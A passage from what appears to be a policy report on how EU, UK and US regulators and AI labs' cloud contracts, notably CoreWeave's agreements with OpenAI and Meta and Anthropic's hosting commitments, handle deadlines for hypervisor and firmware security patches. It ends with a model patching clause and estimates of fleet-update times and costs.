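### What the EU overseers did in 2026

In their first year of oversight, the ESAs asked critical providers about AI-assisted attacks. On 25 June 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a warning about cyberattacks that use frontier AI models. In ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks*, the ESAs responded that they were already discussing countermeasures with critical providers.

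The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) gave more detail on 31 July in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). They had asked relevant providers how they identified the new risks, what protections they had installed and how they were using AI models. The ESAs used the answers in setting their priorities for 2027, when they expect their examinations to test how well providers are prepared for AI-assisted attacks.

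The statement does not mention any recommendation to a provider, on patching or anything else. The ESAs may still have made some, since DORA only requires them to publish refusals and failures to respond. A provider could have accepted a recommendation to patch faster, and a customer choosing a provider would have no way of knowing.

The same statement suggests, as examples rather than requirements, that banks look into automated patching for high-risk systems, including their backups, and enforce security standards on hardware and software suppliers. *Frontier AI And DORA*, a law firm alert on Mondaq, says the statement creates no new legal duties for technology providers but predicts that banks will start asking their suppliers harder questions.

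Supervisors also have to divide their attention between security flaws and outages. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's summary, *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About 29% began with a failure at a supplier, which supports the case for overseeing suppliers directly. But system failures caused about 51% of incidents, and only about 10% were cybersecurity incidents. A supervisor who set priorities by these figures would check a cloud provider's backup power before its hypervisor patches. The figures may understate the danger from cyberattacks, because data theft, unlike an outage, can go unnoticed for months.

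### The UK's power to give orders

The UK has a similar system for "critical third parties". Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The PRA, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then share oversight of the supplier.

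The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to nobody until the Treasury made its first designations. FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* lists four companies, all designated on 13 July 2026:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL;
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited;
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited;
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited.

On 17 November the Treasury designated five more firms as critical third parties: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, none of which is a general-purpose cloud provider (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

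Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the broad principles that UK financial firms already follow. They must also test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. The rules do not set a number of days for patching.

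However, a regulator can set a deadline itself by giving a provider a binding order, called a direction. The regulator can require the provider to do something or stop doing it, and specify "the time by which" it must comply. The regulator must believe the order is necessary or expedient for one of its objectives, such as financial stability. For example, if a dangerous hypervisor flaw affected UK banks, a regulator could order Microsoft to patch the hosts that serve them within 72 hours.

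The regulator can make the order take effect immediately if it reasonably considers this necessary. The provider may object and take the case to a tribunal, but an urgent order can take effect before the outcome.

The Act also addresses one of a provider's better reasons for delay, which is that customers might claim damages for the downtime. A provider that follows the regulator's order in good faith is not liable for damages if the regulator gave the order to reduce a threat to the financial system. DORA's recommendations offer no such protection.

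The penalties for disobeying are weaker. A regulator can publish a statement that the provider broke the rules, and it can restrict, set conditions on or ban the provider's business with financial firms. These parts of the Act do not provide for fines. The regulator may impose a restriction or ban only if it is satisfied that doing so will not threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, which is hard to establish when thousands of firms depend on the provider.

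Customers cannot enforce the rules themselves, because the Act excludes this system from the section that lets people sue for damages over breaches of regulators' rules. A customer harmed by a late patch therefore has to rely on its contract.

It is too early to know how the regulators will use these powers. When the first designations took effect, National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* called this the main open question. The FCA's account of the system lists the designations but no direction to a provider.

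### The US power to examine suppliers

The US system is older and does not depend on a list of designated companies. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies regulate and examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The agencies could therefore examine a neocloud that ran part of a bank's core systems, even if it were too small to threaten the financial system.

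The Act's list of services dates from when banks kept records on paper. It includes sorting cheques, preparing statements, bookkeeping, accounting and "similar functions". A cloud provider that runs a bank's ledger fits the list fairly well. A provider that only rents the bank a bare server could argue that it supplies equipment and that the bank still performs the function itself.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that staff from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had examined an Amazon facility in Virginia that April. Bank regulators keep their examination reports confidential, so the public cannot tell whether examiners asked about hypervisor patches or what they thought of the answers.

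The agencies have also taken formal action directly against technology suppliers. In 2013, they reached an enforcement agreement with Jack Henry, a company that processes transactions for banks, over its disaster recovery, after Hurricane Sandy disrupted one of its centres the year before. However, the agencies were responding to an outage that had already happened, and Jack Henry specialised in bank technology. A cloud company that earns most of its money outside banking might resist for longer.

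US incident-notification rules do not fill the gap. A 2021 rule requires a bank's suppliers to notify the bank as soon as possible about a security incident that has materially disrupted their services for at least four hours, or is likely to. An unexploited hypervisor flaw would not normally qualify, however long the provider left it unpatched.

### The sanctions compared

| Question | EU | UK | US |
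|---|---|---|---|
| Which suppliers are covered? | 19 designated companies | Nine designated companies | Any supplier that performs a covered service for a bank |
| Can a supervisor set a patching date? | It can recommend one | It can order one | Perhaps through an enforcement order; no public case concerns a cloud provider's patching |
| Can it fine a provider for refusing to patch? | No, only for withholding information or reports, or obstructing inspections | The Act's provisions on critical third parties include no fine | Depends on whether general banking law reaches the supplier |
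| Does the public learn of a refusal? | Usually | If the regulator publishes a statement or notice | Only if the agencies take public action |
| What is the strongest sanction? | Ordering financial firms to stop using the service | Banning the provider from serving financial firms | An enforcement order against the supplier, or action against the bank |

The UK's power of direction is the best suited of the three to requiring an urgent patch, because it can bind the provider to a date before anyone has attacked. Unlike FedRAMP's rules, none of the three systems gives providers a standing deadline for each new flaw, so supervisors must know there is a problem and decide to act.

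### What supervisors can and cannot achieve

A cloud provider cannot refuse supervisors' questions by citing other customers' rights, as it can with even its largest customers. Supervisors can also compare providers. If one said it could not patch its hosts within a week, the Lead Overseer could check whether its competitors were already doing so, whereas a bank negotiating alone usually has to take the provider's word.

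A regulator's inspection is too slow to speed up today's patch, but it can lead a provider to hire more engineers or redesign its hosts so that it can update them without a restart. If this cut the normal patching time from 45 days to seven, customers would benefit every time a new flaw appeared. The EU's procedure suits long-term problems like this, although the ESAs have yet to show publicly that it works.

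Supervisors have the legal right to inspect the hypervisor and firmware, but it is harder to say how well they can check them. Large providers write much of this software themselves, and few people outside those companies know it well, so an examination team would have to rely heavily on records that the provider's staff prepared.

EU supervisors also face the problem that much of the engineering behind the largest clouds takes place in the US, while several of the designated companies are European subsidiaries. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited even though the list of designated companies included some EU subsidiaries. DORA lets inspectors visit sites outside the EU only if the provider consents and the country's authorities do not object. The Lead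 Overseer can still demand documents from the designated company and fine it for withholding them.

The most serious weakness is that a supervisor may be unable to carry out its strongest threat. Banning banks from using AWS because it patched too slowly could cause the disruption that regulators exist to prevent. The laws reflect this worry. EU supervisors must consider whether a suspension would endanger a bank's operations, and UK regulators may not impose a ban that threatens stability.

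Threats of smaller sanctions would be more credible. Under DORA, a supervisor can partly suspend the "use or deployment" of a service, which seems to let it stop banks from moving new systems to a provider while existing ones keep running. UK regulators can prohibit new arrangements with a provider or attach conditions to its services. A ban on new business would deprive the provider of future sales from the first day without forcing any bank to shut down its payments.

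An AI lab would benefit from these powers only if the provider also patched faster for customers outside finance. UK oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector, and DORA oversight covers services to financial firms. The theft of model weights would not interrupt bank payments, so a financial supervisor would have little reason to treat the risk as urgent.

A provider could cite AI labs as a reason to patch slowly. Before the Lead Overseer issues a recommendation, the provider has 30 days to show how the recommendation would affect customers outside the financial sector, and the Lead Overseer must try to limit disruption to them. The provider could argue that frequent restarts would harm an AI lab's months-long training run. The lab might prefer the restarts to the risk of theft, but under DORA the provider submits this evidence and the lab has no right to be heard.

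## What AI labs' cloud contracts say about security and patching

DORA does not cover AI labs, so a lab gets only the contract terms that its cloud provider accepts. The most detailed public example is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025. OpenAI can test CoreWeave's systems and hold it to a security standard, but the published text contains no patching deadline. The largest labs spend enough to bargain for one, though they have much more leverage before they sign than afterwards.

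### What CoreWeave published and what it withheld

CoreWeave filed the agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires listed companies to publish important contracts. The agreement covers bare-metal servers, so the main concern is firmware.

CoreWeave removed many of the numbers, including the liability limits and the time it has to correct a breach of contract. It published only the titles of the attached exhibits, among them the Service Level Agreement, the Maintenance Policy and the Security Standards. Lawyers would normally put a patching deadline in one of these. The order forms, which override the other documents in a conflict, are also confidential. OpenAI may therefore have a deadline that the public cannot see.

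The main text does not mention patches. It mentions firmware once, in the definition of a "Hardware Failure", which includes firmware bugs that put a GPU server out of service for reasons outside CoreWeave's reasonable control. The definition does not cover a dangerous firmware flaw in a server that keeps running.

### The security standard and the price of a stricter one

CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as it protects its own and other companies' data. It must also follow the withheld Security Standards and keep up with recognised industry standards, such as ISO standards and SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a company's security controls). CoreWeave "continuously" warrants that it and its subcontractors meet all these requirements.

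A continuous warranty is useful for patching because OpenAI can claim a breach before anyone has attacked. But OpenAI still has to identify a rule that the late patch broke. Industry standards of this kind generally let each company set its own patching deadlines, so a provider that allows itself 60 days can patch on day 59 and still comply. OpenAI would have a better case if CoreWeave patched its own management controllers within a week and left OpenAI's unpatched for two months.

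If OpenAI wants stricter security than the current standards, the agreement treats this as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave must provide the feature unless it is "technologically or commercially impracticable", and OpenAI must pay the cost plus a margin similar to the one on CoreWeave's other services. For example, if seven-day firmware patching required extra engineers and spare servers costing $10 million a year, OpenAI would pay the $10 million plus the margin.

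This is better than having no right to ask, because CoreWeave can't refuse without a reason or block the request by setting an absurd price. However, both companies have to sign an addendum before the new standard applies. If they disagree about whether a request is practicable, they must meet within 10 days and agree on a reasonable alternative, but the published text has no provision for what happens if they can't agree. CoreWeave could also fairly object to any deadline that started running before its hardware supplier had released a fix.

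Another part of the same clause could slow patching. When CoreWeave replaces or modifies part of the service, the change must not reduce performance, availability or security. Some security fixes make hardware slower, so CoreWeave might want OpenAI's consent before installing one, even though leaving the flaw in place would be worse for security.

### OpenAI's right to test CoreWeave's systems

OpenAI is allowed to scan CoreWeave's systems for vulnerabilities and to try to break into them. It must take reasonable care not to cause a security incident, and any downtime it causes does not count against CoreWeave's service levels. OpenAI can apparently start a test when it likes, whereas a bank testing Google under DORA has to join a pooled test.

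The right is fairly well suited to checking firmware. A tester on a bare-metal server may be able to read the version number of a network card's firmware, as SemiAnalysis did, or find a management controller that customers should not be able to reach. The right is less suited to discovering new flaws, because OpenAI is not allowed to reverse-engineer CoreWeave's systems or try to derive their source code, except as part of agreed development work.

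OpenAI must promptly hand over its results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information. (The two companies share the rights to results about equipment built to OpenAI's specifications.) OpenAI therefore could not warn CoreWeave's other customers about a flaw it had found, or enlist them to put pressure on CoreWeave, as Nanos and colleagues did with slow providers. Confidentiality protects those customers while the flaw remains open, but it also protects a provider that takes too long to fix it.

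Under their published agreement, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI of a "Security Incident", which requires that someone has lost, disclosed or gained access to confidential information, or entered a subcontractor's facilities. CoreWeave therefore does not have to report every serious flaw it finds. Microsoft's terms for its own suppliers define a security incident more broadly, to include a weakness that an attacker is reasonably likely to exploit with serious effect. A large customer can evidently ask for this broader definition.

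### How much notice CoreWeave must give before maintenance

CoreWeave must give at least five business days' notice of planned maintenance and at least 24 hours' notice of "planned critical maintenance". If it interrupts the service without following these rules, the interruption counts against its service levels.

These are minimum notice periods, not deadlines for finishing the work. A provider could wait six weeks, give 24 hours' notice and still comply. The rules can also delay an urgent patch that requires a restart. FedRAMP's shortest deadline, 12 hours, would pass before CoreWeave's notice period ended, though CoreWeave could use a mitigation that did not interrupt the service.

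CoreWeave also may not suspend OpenAI's service for maintenance unless both companies have agreed to the outage. This protects OpenAI's training runs, but CoreWeave may need OpenAI's cooperation to install an urgent firmware update.

### Damages and termination

CoreWeave's liability for breaching the security standards has a cap separate from its general liability cap. Companies often negotiate a separate cap to set a higher limit for security failures, but CoreWeave withheld the amounts of both caps. The agreement also generally excludes liability for lost revenue, which could be OpenAI's largest loss if a competitor obtained its model weights.

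Neither the cap nor the exclusion applies to wilful misconduct, gross negligence or breaches of confidentiality. OpenAI could argue that leaving a known and exploited firmware flaw open for months was grossly negligent. It could also argue that a theft of weights was a breach of confidentiality, because CoreWeave must protect confidential information as carefully as its own most important secrets. CoreWeave would reply that the separate security cap would then be almost pointless, and the published text does not settle the question.

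OpenAI's position is weaker if it cannot show that the late patch violated the security standards. OpenAI is responsible for securing its own software and data on the servers, except to the extent that CoreWeave's breach of those standards caused the incident. Unless the standards set a patching deadline in days, the two companies could argue for years over whether 45 days was too long.

CoreWeave must also cover claims that outsiders bring against OpenAI over a security incident, to the extent that the same kind of breach caused it. An earlier CoreWeave customer agreement was broader, covering outsiders' claims over any security incident except to the extent that the customer had caused it. A term like that gives the provider a reason to patch quickly even without an agreed deadline.

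OpenAI can terminate the agreement for a material breach that CoreWeave fails to correct within a set period, whose length CoreWeave withheld. CoreWeave gets more time if it has begun to correct the breach, is making its best efforts and can finish within a longer limit. A provider can correct a late patch by installing it. It could then be late again the next month and get another correction period, unless one of the withheld passages deals with repeated breaches.

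Which document the companies put a patching deadline in also matters. Any material violation of the Maintenance Policy or an order form automatically counts as a material breach of the agreement, but a violation of the Security Standards does not. If the deadline were in the Security Standards, OpenAI would first have to show that missing it was serious enough to be a material breach.

### OpenAI's usual terms for suppliers

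OpenAI publishes more specific patching terms for the companies that supply it. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) come closer to an enforceable deadline than the published part of the CoreWeave agreement does:

| Part of an enforceable deadline | OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, published text | OpenAI's supplier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | None specified | All flaws affecting the supplier's services, ranked by risk; a fixed limit for critical and high-severity flaws affecting OpenAI's data |
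| Start of the clock | None | Release and assessment of the patch; discovery of the flaw for the fixed limit |
| Length | None | A time "commensurate with the risk"; 60 days for the fixed limit |
| Exceptions | None specific to patching | The supplier may instead promptly tell OpenAI about compensating controls and the remaining risk |
| Proof | OpenAI's own tests; information about the standards on request | Test summaries, yearly outside audits, and OpenAI's reviews of records and facilities |
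| Consequence | Capped damages; termination if CoreWeave does not correct a material breach | Some costs after an incident; otherwise the remedies in the main agreement |

The 60-day limit is twice the 30 days that FedRAMP's older rule allowed for critical and high risks. It appears under the penetration testing heading, so a supplier could argue that it applies only to flaws found in the yearly tests. A supplier that misses the limit can still comply by describing its other protections, much as FedRAMP's VDR rules let providers lower a flaw's rating and patch later.

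The terms require a supplier to automatically enforce "timely patches" for firmware on servers and other hardware that process OpenAI's data. The supplier must also require its own suppliers to maintain safeguards at least as strict (a "flow-down"). If this requirement applied to a cloud provider, the provider would have to seek security promises from its suppliers, perhaps including the makers of its server firmware. A neocloud would probably struggle to get such a promise from Nvidia.

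It is unclear whether any of these terms apply to OpenAI's large cloud providers. OpenAI describes them as part of its agreements with suppliers in general, but in the May 2025 agreement it accepted that terms from its "vendor onboarding process" would not bind CoreWeave. The current version of the supplier terms also dates from June 2025, after both companies had signed. The 60-day limit applies to suppliers of hosted or online services, which OpenAI defines as software and platform services or "similar" ones, so it might not cover bare-metal servers. The withheld Security Standards could still include some or all of the supplier terms.

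### The Meta agreement and other filed contracts

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, has no patching deadline in its published text either, and CoreWeave again withheld the security exhibit. CoreWeave promises to meet "the standards of industry practice" and not to "materially decrease" the security of its service. If CoreWeave took 45 days to install firmware when Meta signed, it could keep taking 45 days without breaking the second promise.

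The two agreements differ in ways that affect patching:

| Subject | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter security or other new features | CoreWeave may choose to provide them if feasible | CoreWeave must provide them unless impracticable, once both agree on an addendum |
| Customer's right to test the provider's systems | None in the published text | Yes |
| Urgent maintenance | CoreWeave may suspend the service at its own discretion | Normally at least 24 hours' notice and an agreed outage |
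| Security failure treated as a breach of confidentiality | Expressly ruled out | Left open |

OpenAI obtained better terms than Meta on almost every point, but CoreWeave can probably install an emergency patch faster for Meta. Meta's contract lets CoreWeave restrict service at any time for emergency maintenance or to protect its systems, without liability for the interruption. OpenAI appears to have bargained hard for uptime, and uptime clauses can conflict with quick patching.

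Meta has the unusual power to cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave fails to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its security practices. Meta could use this to ask how long firmware updates take. But cutting off access would mean moving Meta's work off CoreWeave's servers, so the power is more useful for getting information than for making CoreWeave patch.

A financing document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha identifies an earlier agreement between OpenAI and CoreWeave, dated 7 March 2025, and an amendment to it, but does not give the security terms of either. OpenAI also has a contract worth more than $20 billion with the chip company Cerebras, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported that Cerebras will host the equipment. OpenAI will therefore depend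 on one company for both the chips and the data centres under this contract, which could make it clearer who is responsible for a late firmware update.

Neither AWS's shared responsibility model nor the terms that Google and Oracle describe for banks include a patching deadline. A customer who accepts a provider's standard terms is unlikely to get more than a bank does. A frontier lab can negotiate its own terms, but labs and providers usually don't publish them.

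### What labs can bargain with

Anthropic has disclosed more about its dependence on cloud providers than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, became available on 26 October. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

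Anthropic has agreed to spend large sums with its hosts. Two Hindustan Times articles give the figures for the larger companies: *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* covers those three, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* covers SpaceXAI. The figures for the two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda, come from a report on a draft of the filing, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

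| Host | Anthropic's spending commitment |
|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, through 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, through April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion in total, through 2033 and 2034 respectively |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion |

Before it signs, a lab offering $110 billion can ask for terms that a bank cannot. A patching deadline would be a small part of the total cost, and the provider would have a strong reason to agree. After the lab signs, the spending commitment reduces its leverage. Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic must pay Amazon the minimum even if it uses less computing power, and can cancel only for a material breach by Amazon. Anthropic therefore cannot punish slow patching by spending less.

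This makes the definition of a material breach important. If repeated late patches counted, Anthropic could use a few overdue firmware updates to escape a ten-year commitment. That would give Amazon a strong incentive to patch on time, but an equally strong one to reject the clause during negotiations. A modest penalty for each missed deadline would be easier to agree on and easier for Anthropic to use.

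The filing also has 33 exhibits. The terms that Rijo (2026) highlights in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* concern loans, shares and voting rights. These terms show that Anthropic and its suppliers can agree on detailed conditions when money is at stake, such as linking $30 billion of Google's funding to revenue targets. A condition based on patching times would be no harder to write.

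### Smaller hosts depend more on their customers

A lab has more influence over a neocloud than over Amazon or Google, because the neocloud may have few other large customers. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and one other customer for 15%, according to CoreWeave's share-sale filing (Fortune, 2025). CoreWeave's revenue that year was $1.92 billion. By September 2025, it valued its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion.

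Labs therefore have the most leverage over the kind of provider that most needs to improve. A neocloud that patches monthly and relies on one lab for much of its revenue would probably agree to patch faster if the lab made that a condition of its next order.

CoreWeave is partly protected from a customer's threat to leave. Through 2032, Nvidia, one of its shareholders, must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). A lab's departure would still hurt CoreWeave's reputation and growth, but would not necessarily leave the company with unsold capacity.

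### Labs and hosts own shares in each other

OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave stock as part of the two companies' first deal (CoreWeave, 2025). Shareholders can ask questions that ordinary customers can't, but a holding of this size does not let OpenAI run the company. OpenAI would also lose money if it publicly criticised CoreWeave's patching and the share price fell.

Amazon has no votes or board seat at Anthropic, which caps Amazon's stake at 12%, but the investment gives Amazon a financial reason to keep the servers secure that it does not have with most customers. Amazon would lose part of its investment if thieves took Anthropic's weights and the company's value collapsed. In an emergency, that incentive may help Anthropic more than a contract claim would, though it gives Anthropic no right to choose the date of a patch.

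The same hosts also compete with Anthropic and sell its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in a draft of its IPO filing that relying on so few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute". A dispute with Amazon over firmware might put both Anthropic's computing power and its sales at risk.

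### Whether a lab can move to another cloud

Anthropic uses several clouds and four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has. Anthropic can give new work to the provider with the best security record and check one provider's claims about what is practicable against another's performance.

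Moving existing work in a hurry is much harder. Anthropic has told investors that its other infrastructure might not make up for the loss of a large facility, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek news report. The Morningstar analyst distinguishes capacity that a lab has contracted for from capacity that has power and is ready to use. Only the second kind would help a lab that had to move work quickly because of a firmware flaw.

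Anthropic also says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", meaning that its customers want more than its computers can supply. A shortage weakens the lab's threat to leave, because the provider can find another buyer. It also gives the lab a reason to postpone patches itself, because a server that is offline for an update cannot train models or serve customers.

Either side could end Anthropic's original agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's filing quoted by Willison (2026). The companies have since enlarged the arrangement and may have changed that term. A short notice period helps a customer leave a provider that is slow to patch, but it also lets the provider drop a demanding customer. SpaceX trains its own Grok models at the same sites, so it could have ended the agreements and used the servers itself if Anthropic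 had demanded patching terms that SpaceX considered too expensive.

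## Writing an enforceable deadline for hypervisor and firmware patches

The published contracts between AI labs and their cloud providers contain no patching deadline, but a lab with enough bargaining power could negotiate one. The hard part is choosing a deadline the provider can meet. A provider that agrees to an impossible deadline will either miss it or rush out patches that break its servers.

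### A model clause

The following clause covers the six parts of an enforceable deadline. Its numbers are a starting point for negotiation.

1. *Flaws covered.* Any flaw in a hypervisor, host operating system or firmware serving the lab that could let an attacker escape from a virtual machine, read or change the lab's data, or take control of firmware or a management controller.
2. *Start of the clock.* The mitigation deadline runs from the moment a workaround or fix exists. The remediation deadline runs from the moment a fix exists.
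3. *Length.* The provider must mitigate within 24 hours. It must remediate hypervisor and host flaws within 7 days and firmware flaws within 30 days, or within 72 hours and 7 days if attackers are already exploiting them. It must withdraw any server it cannot patch in time.
4. *Exceptions.* The lab may postpone an update to its own servers for a limited time. The provider may pause a rollout once, for up to 48 hours, if the update damages servers in a test group.
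5. *Proof.* The provider must give the lab a record of the version running on each server that serves it, signed by the hardware where possible.
6. *Consequence.* The remedies grow with the delay, from a lower fee to a right to leave.

### Defining the flaws and starting the clock

The clause defines flaws by their effect because severity scores can differ, as they did for PwnEscape, and because a score does not measure the danger to model weights. It leaves out flaws that only crash a server, since ordinary uptime terms already give the provider a reason to fix those.

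Nobody is likely to know a flaw's full effect on the first day. PwnEscape, for example, at first looked like only a memory leak. The clause should therefore cover a flaw as soon as the supplier, CISA or a published exploit indicates that it *may* have one of the listed effects. The provider can then try to show that it has none of them.

Starting the remediation clock when a fix exists answers the fairest objection to a short deadline, that nobody can install a patch that has not been written. In an alert, Wiley's lawyers raised a similar objection to CISA's timelines, calling them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

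But "exists" needs a definition. For open-source software, it could mean the day the maintainers publish corrected code, even if Linux distributors have not yet packaged it. For firmware, it could mean the day a supplier gives the provider an installable image. A provider that writes its own hypervisor could delay the start of the clock by delaying the fix, so for its own code, both clocks should start when it confirms the flaw.

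"Workaround" needs a definition too, since switching a server off mitigates almost any vulnerability. The clause could limit the term to measures that the supplier recommends or that the provider already uses for other customers.

### How long a fleet update takes

A provider cannot take all its servers offline at once, so it updates them in batches. If each server is out of service for *d* hours, and a fraction *f* of the fleet may be out at the same time, the whole update takes at least *d*/*f* hours. With an hour per server and 2% of the fleet out at once, the update takes at least 50 hours. To finish in 12 hours, the provider would have to take about 8.3% of the fleet offline at once.

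| Time out per server | 1% out at once | 2% out at once | 5% out at once | 8.3% out at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 hours | 25 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 50 hours | 20 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 hours | 200 hours | 100 hours | 40 hours | 24 hours |

An hour may be too little for firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* gives update times for a server with eight GPUs. The part with the main processors takes 63 minutes if its components update in parallel and 85 minutes if they update in sequence. The GPU part takes another 10.5 minutes. Two hours is a reasonable assumption for the whole job, including moving work off the server, restarting it and checking it. A fix for one component can be much faster, since the main start-up firmware takes 8 minutes and the management controller about 25.

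Real rollouts take far longer than this formula suggests. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta updates the firmware on network cards it designed. Meta's standard maintenance system takes about 60 days, at best, to reach over 90% of the fleet. If each update took an hour, fewer than 0.1% of the servers would be offline at any moment, so downtime is not the main constraint.

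Much of the delay comes from scheduling. The standard system visits servers in batches and can update a card only when every server in the same chassis is working, so one broken server delays updates to the others. Meta built a second system that could update individual cards and used it to complete one release in under four weeks. This system also reached the last 5–10% of servers, which the standard one had missed.

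Meta takes about five weeks to test and fully deploy new firmware, including about two weeks of testing. Those figures are for routine releases with no customer enforcing a deadline, so an urgent fix could presumably go faster.

This evidence supports separate deadlines for the two layers. For an exploited hypervisor flaw, a provider could test the patch on a few servers for 12 hours and update the rest in 50, finishing within the 72-hour limit. For an exploited firmware flaw, updating 2% of servers at a time, at two hours each, takes 100 hours, which leaves 68 hours of the week for testing. The ordinary 30-day limit for firmware requires somewhat faster patching than Meta's usual pace, but the provider can update the lab's servers first.

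A 2% limit on the whole fleet also allows a provider to patch one customer's servers much faster. A provider with 100,000 servers could take 2,000 out of service at once. If a lab renting 10,000 GPUs could stop work, the provider could update all 1,250 of the lab's servers in a single batch.

### What faster patching costs

A shorter deadline does not increase the total computing time lost. If the lab's 1,250 servers are each out for an hour, the lab loses 10,000 GPU-hours whether updating them all takes 12 hours or a week. Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, lists Google's on-demand price for a server with eight H100 GPUs as $87.83 an hour. At that price, the lost time is worth about $110,000, though a large customer would probably pay a lower rate.

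The bigger cost is spare capacity. If the provider must keep the lab at full capacity throughout the update, it needs about 200 spare GPUs to take 2% of the GPUs offline at a time, or about 833 to take 8.3% offline. At the same price, keeping 200 spares all year would cost about $19 million, and keeping 833 would cost about $80 million. The lab can avoid most of this cost by accepting slightly less capacity during a security update. The contract should say that this reduction does not count as downtime, or the provider's uptime promise will give it a reason to patch slowly.

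How much an interruption disrupts a lab's work depends on what the servers are doing. For *inference*, in which a trained model answers users' requests, servers mostly work independently or in small groups, so taking 8.3% of them offline reduces capacity by about 8.3%. A lab can schedule this for a quiet time of day.

A *synchronous* training job is different, because all its GPUs must work in step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting such a job takes up to 10 minutes at that scale. If a provider updated the servers in 50 batches and each batch forced a restart, the job would lose more than eight hours, even with spare servers to replace each batch. Stopping the whole job for a one-hour update and restarting it once would take about 70 minutes. The provider should still test the update on spare servers first,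 because a bad patch would otherwise disable the entire cluster.

Labs can also design training to tolerate interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues divided a job into replicas of thousands of GPUs each, so that one could drop out while the others continued. This reduced the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. With 20 replicas, a provider could update one an hour and finish in 20 hours, stalling the job for about an hour in total.

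Large training runs stop often anyway. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job with 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. In a job with about 32,000 GPUs, host maintenance caused only 6.2% of unexpected interruptions, while faulty GPU memory caused 22.9%. Old firmware can also cause interruptions. The NVIDIA release fixed a fault that made GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous running.

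The lab could therefore wait for a failure to apply an update. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a similar method for changes to training code. ByteDance stops training immediately for urgent fixes, while other changes wait until the next failure or, by default, 24 hours, whichever comes first. Replacing failed servers with patched ones would not be enough on its own. Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and at that rate replacements would cover at most 7% of servers in a month.

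The lab's right to postpone an update needs a limit, because a team close to finishing a training run may keep asking for more time. The clause could allow delays of up to 24 hours for an exploited flaw and 72 hours for others, if the lab's head of security approves. The provider would not be in breach during the delay.

Cloud providers already have some of the tools needed to meet a patching deadline. Google Cloud's *Handling GPU host maintenance events* explains that GPU instances cannot move to another host while running, so maintenance stops them. Google gives 90 days' notice of scheduled maintenance for most of its large GPU machines, according to *Manage host events across compute instances*. Customers can start scheduled maintenance themselves instead of waiting. A patching clause could require the provider to let customers start maintenance for each security update as soon as the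 update is ready.

Google gives customers 7 days' notice of emergency maintenance if they opt in and a few hours' notice otherwise. The reasons it lists for such maintenance are all faults, such as failed disks and overheated GPUs, so a lab should make sure its contract also treats a dangerous security flaw as an emergency.

### When a supplier has not released a patch

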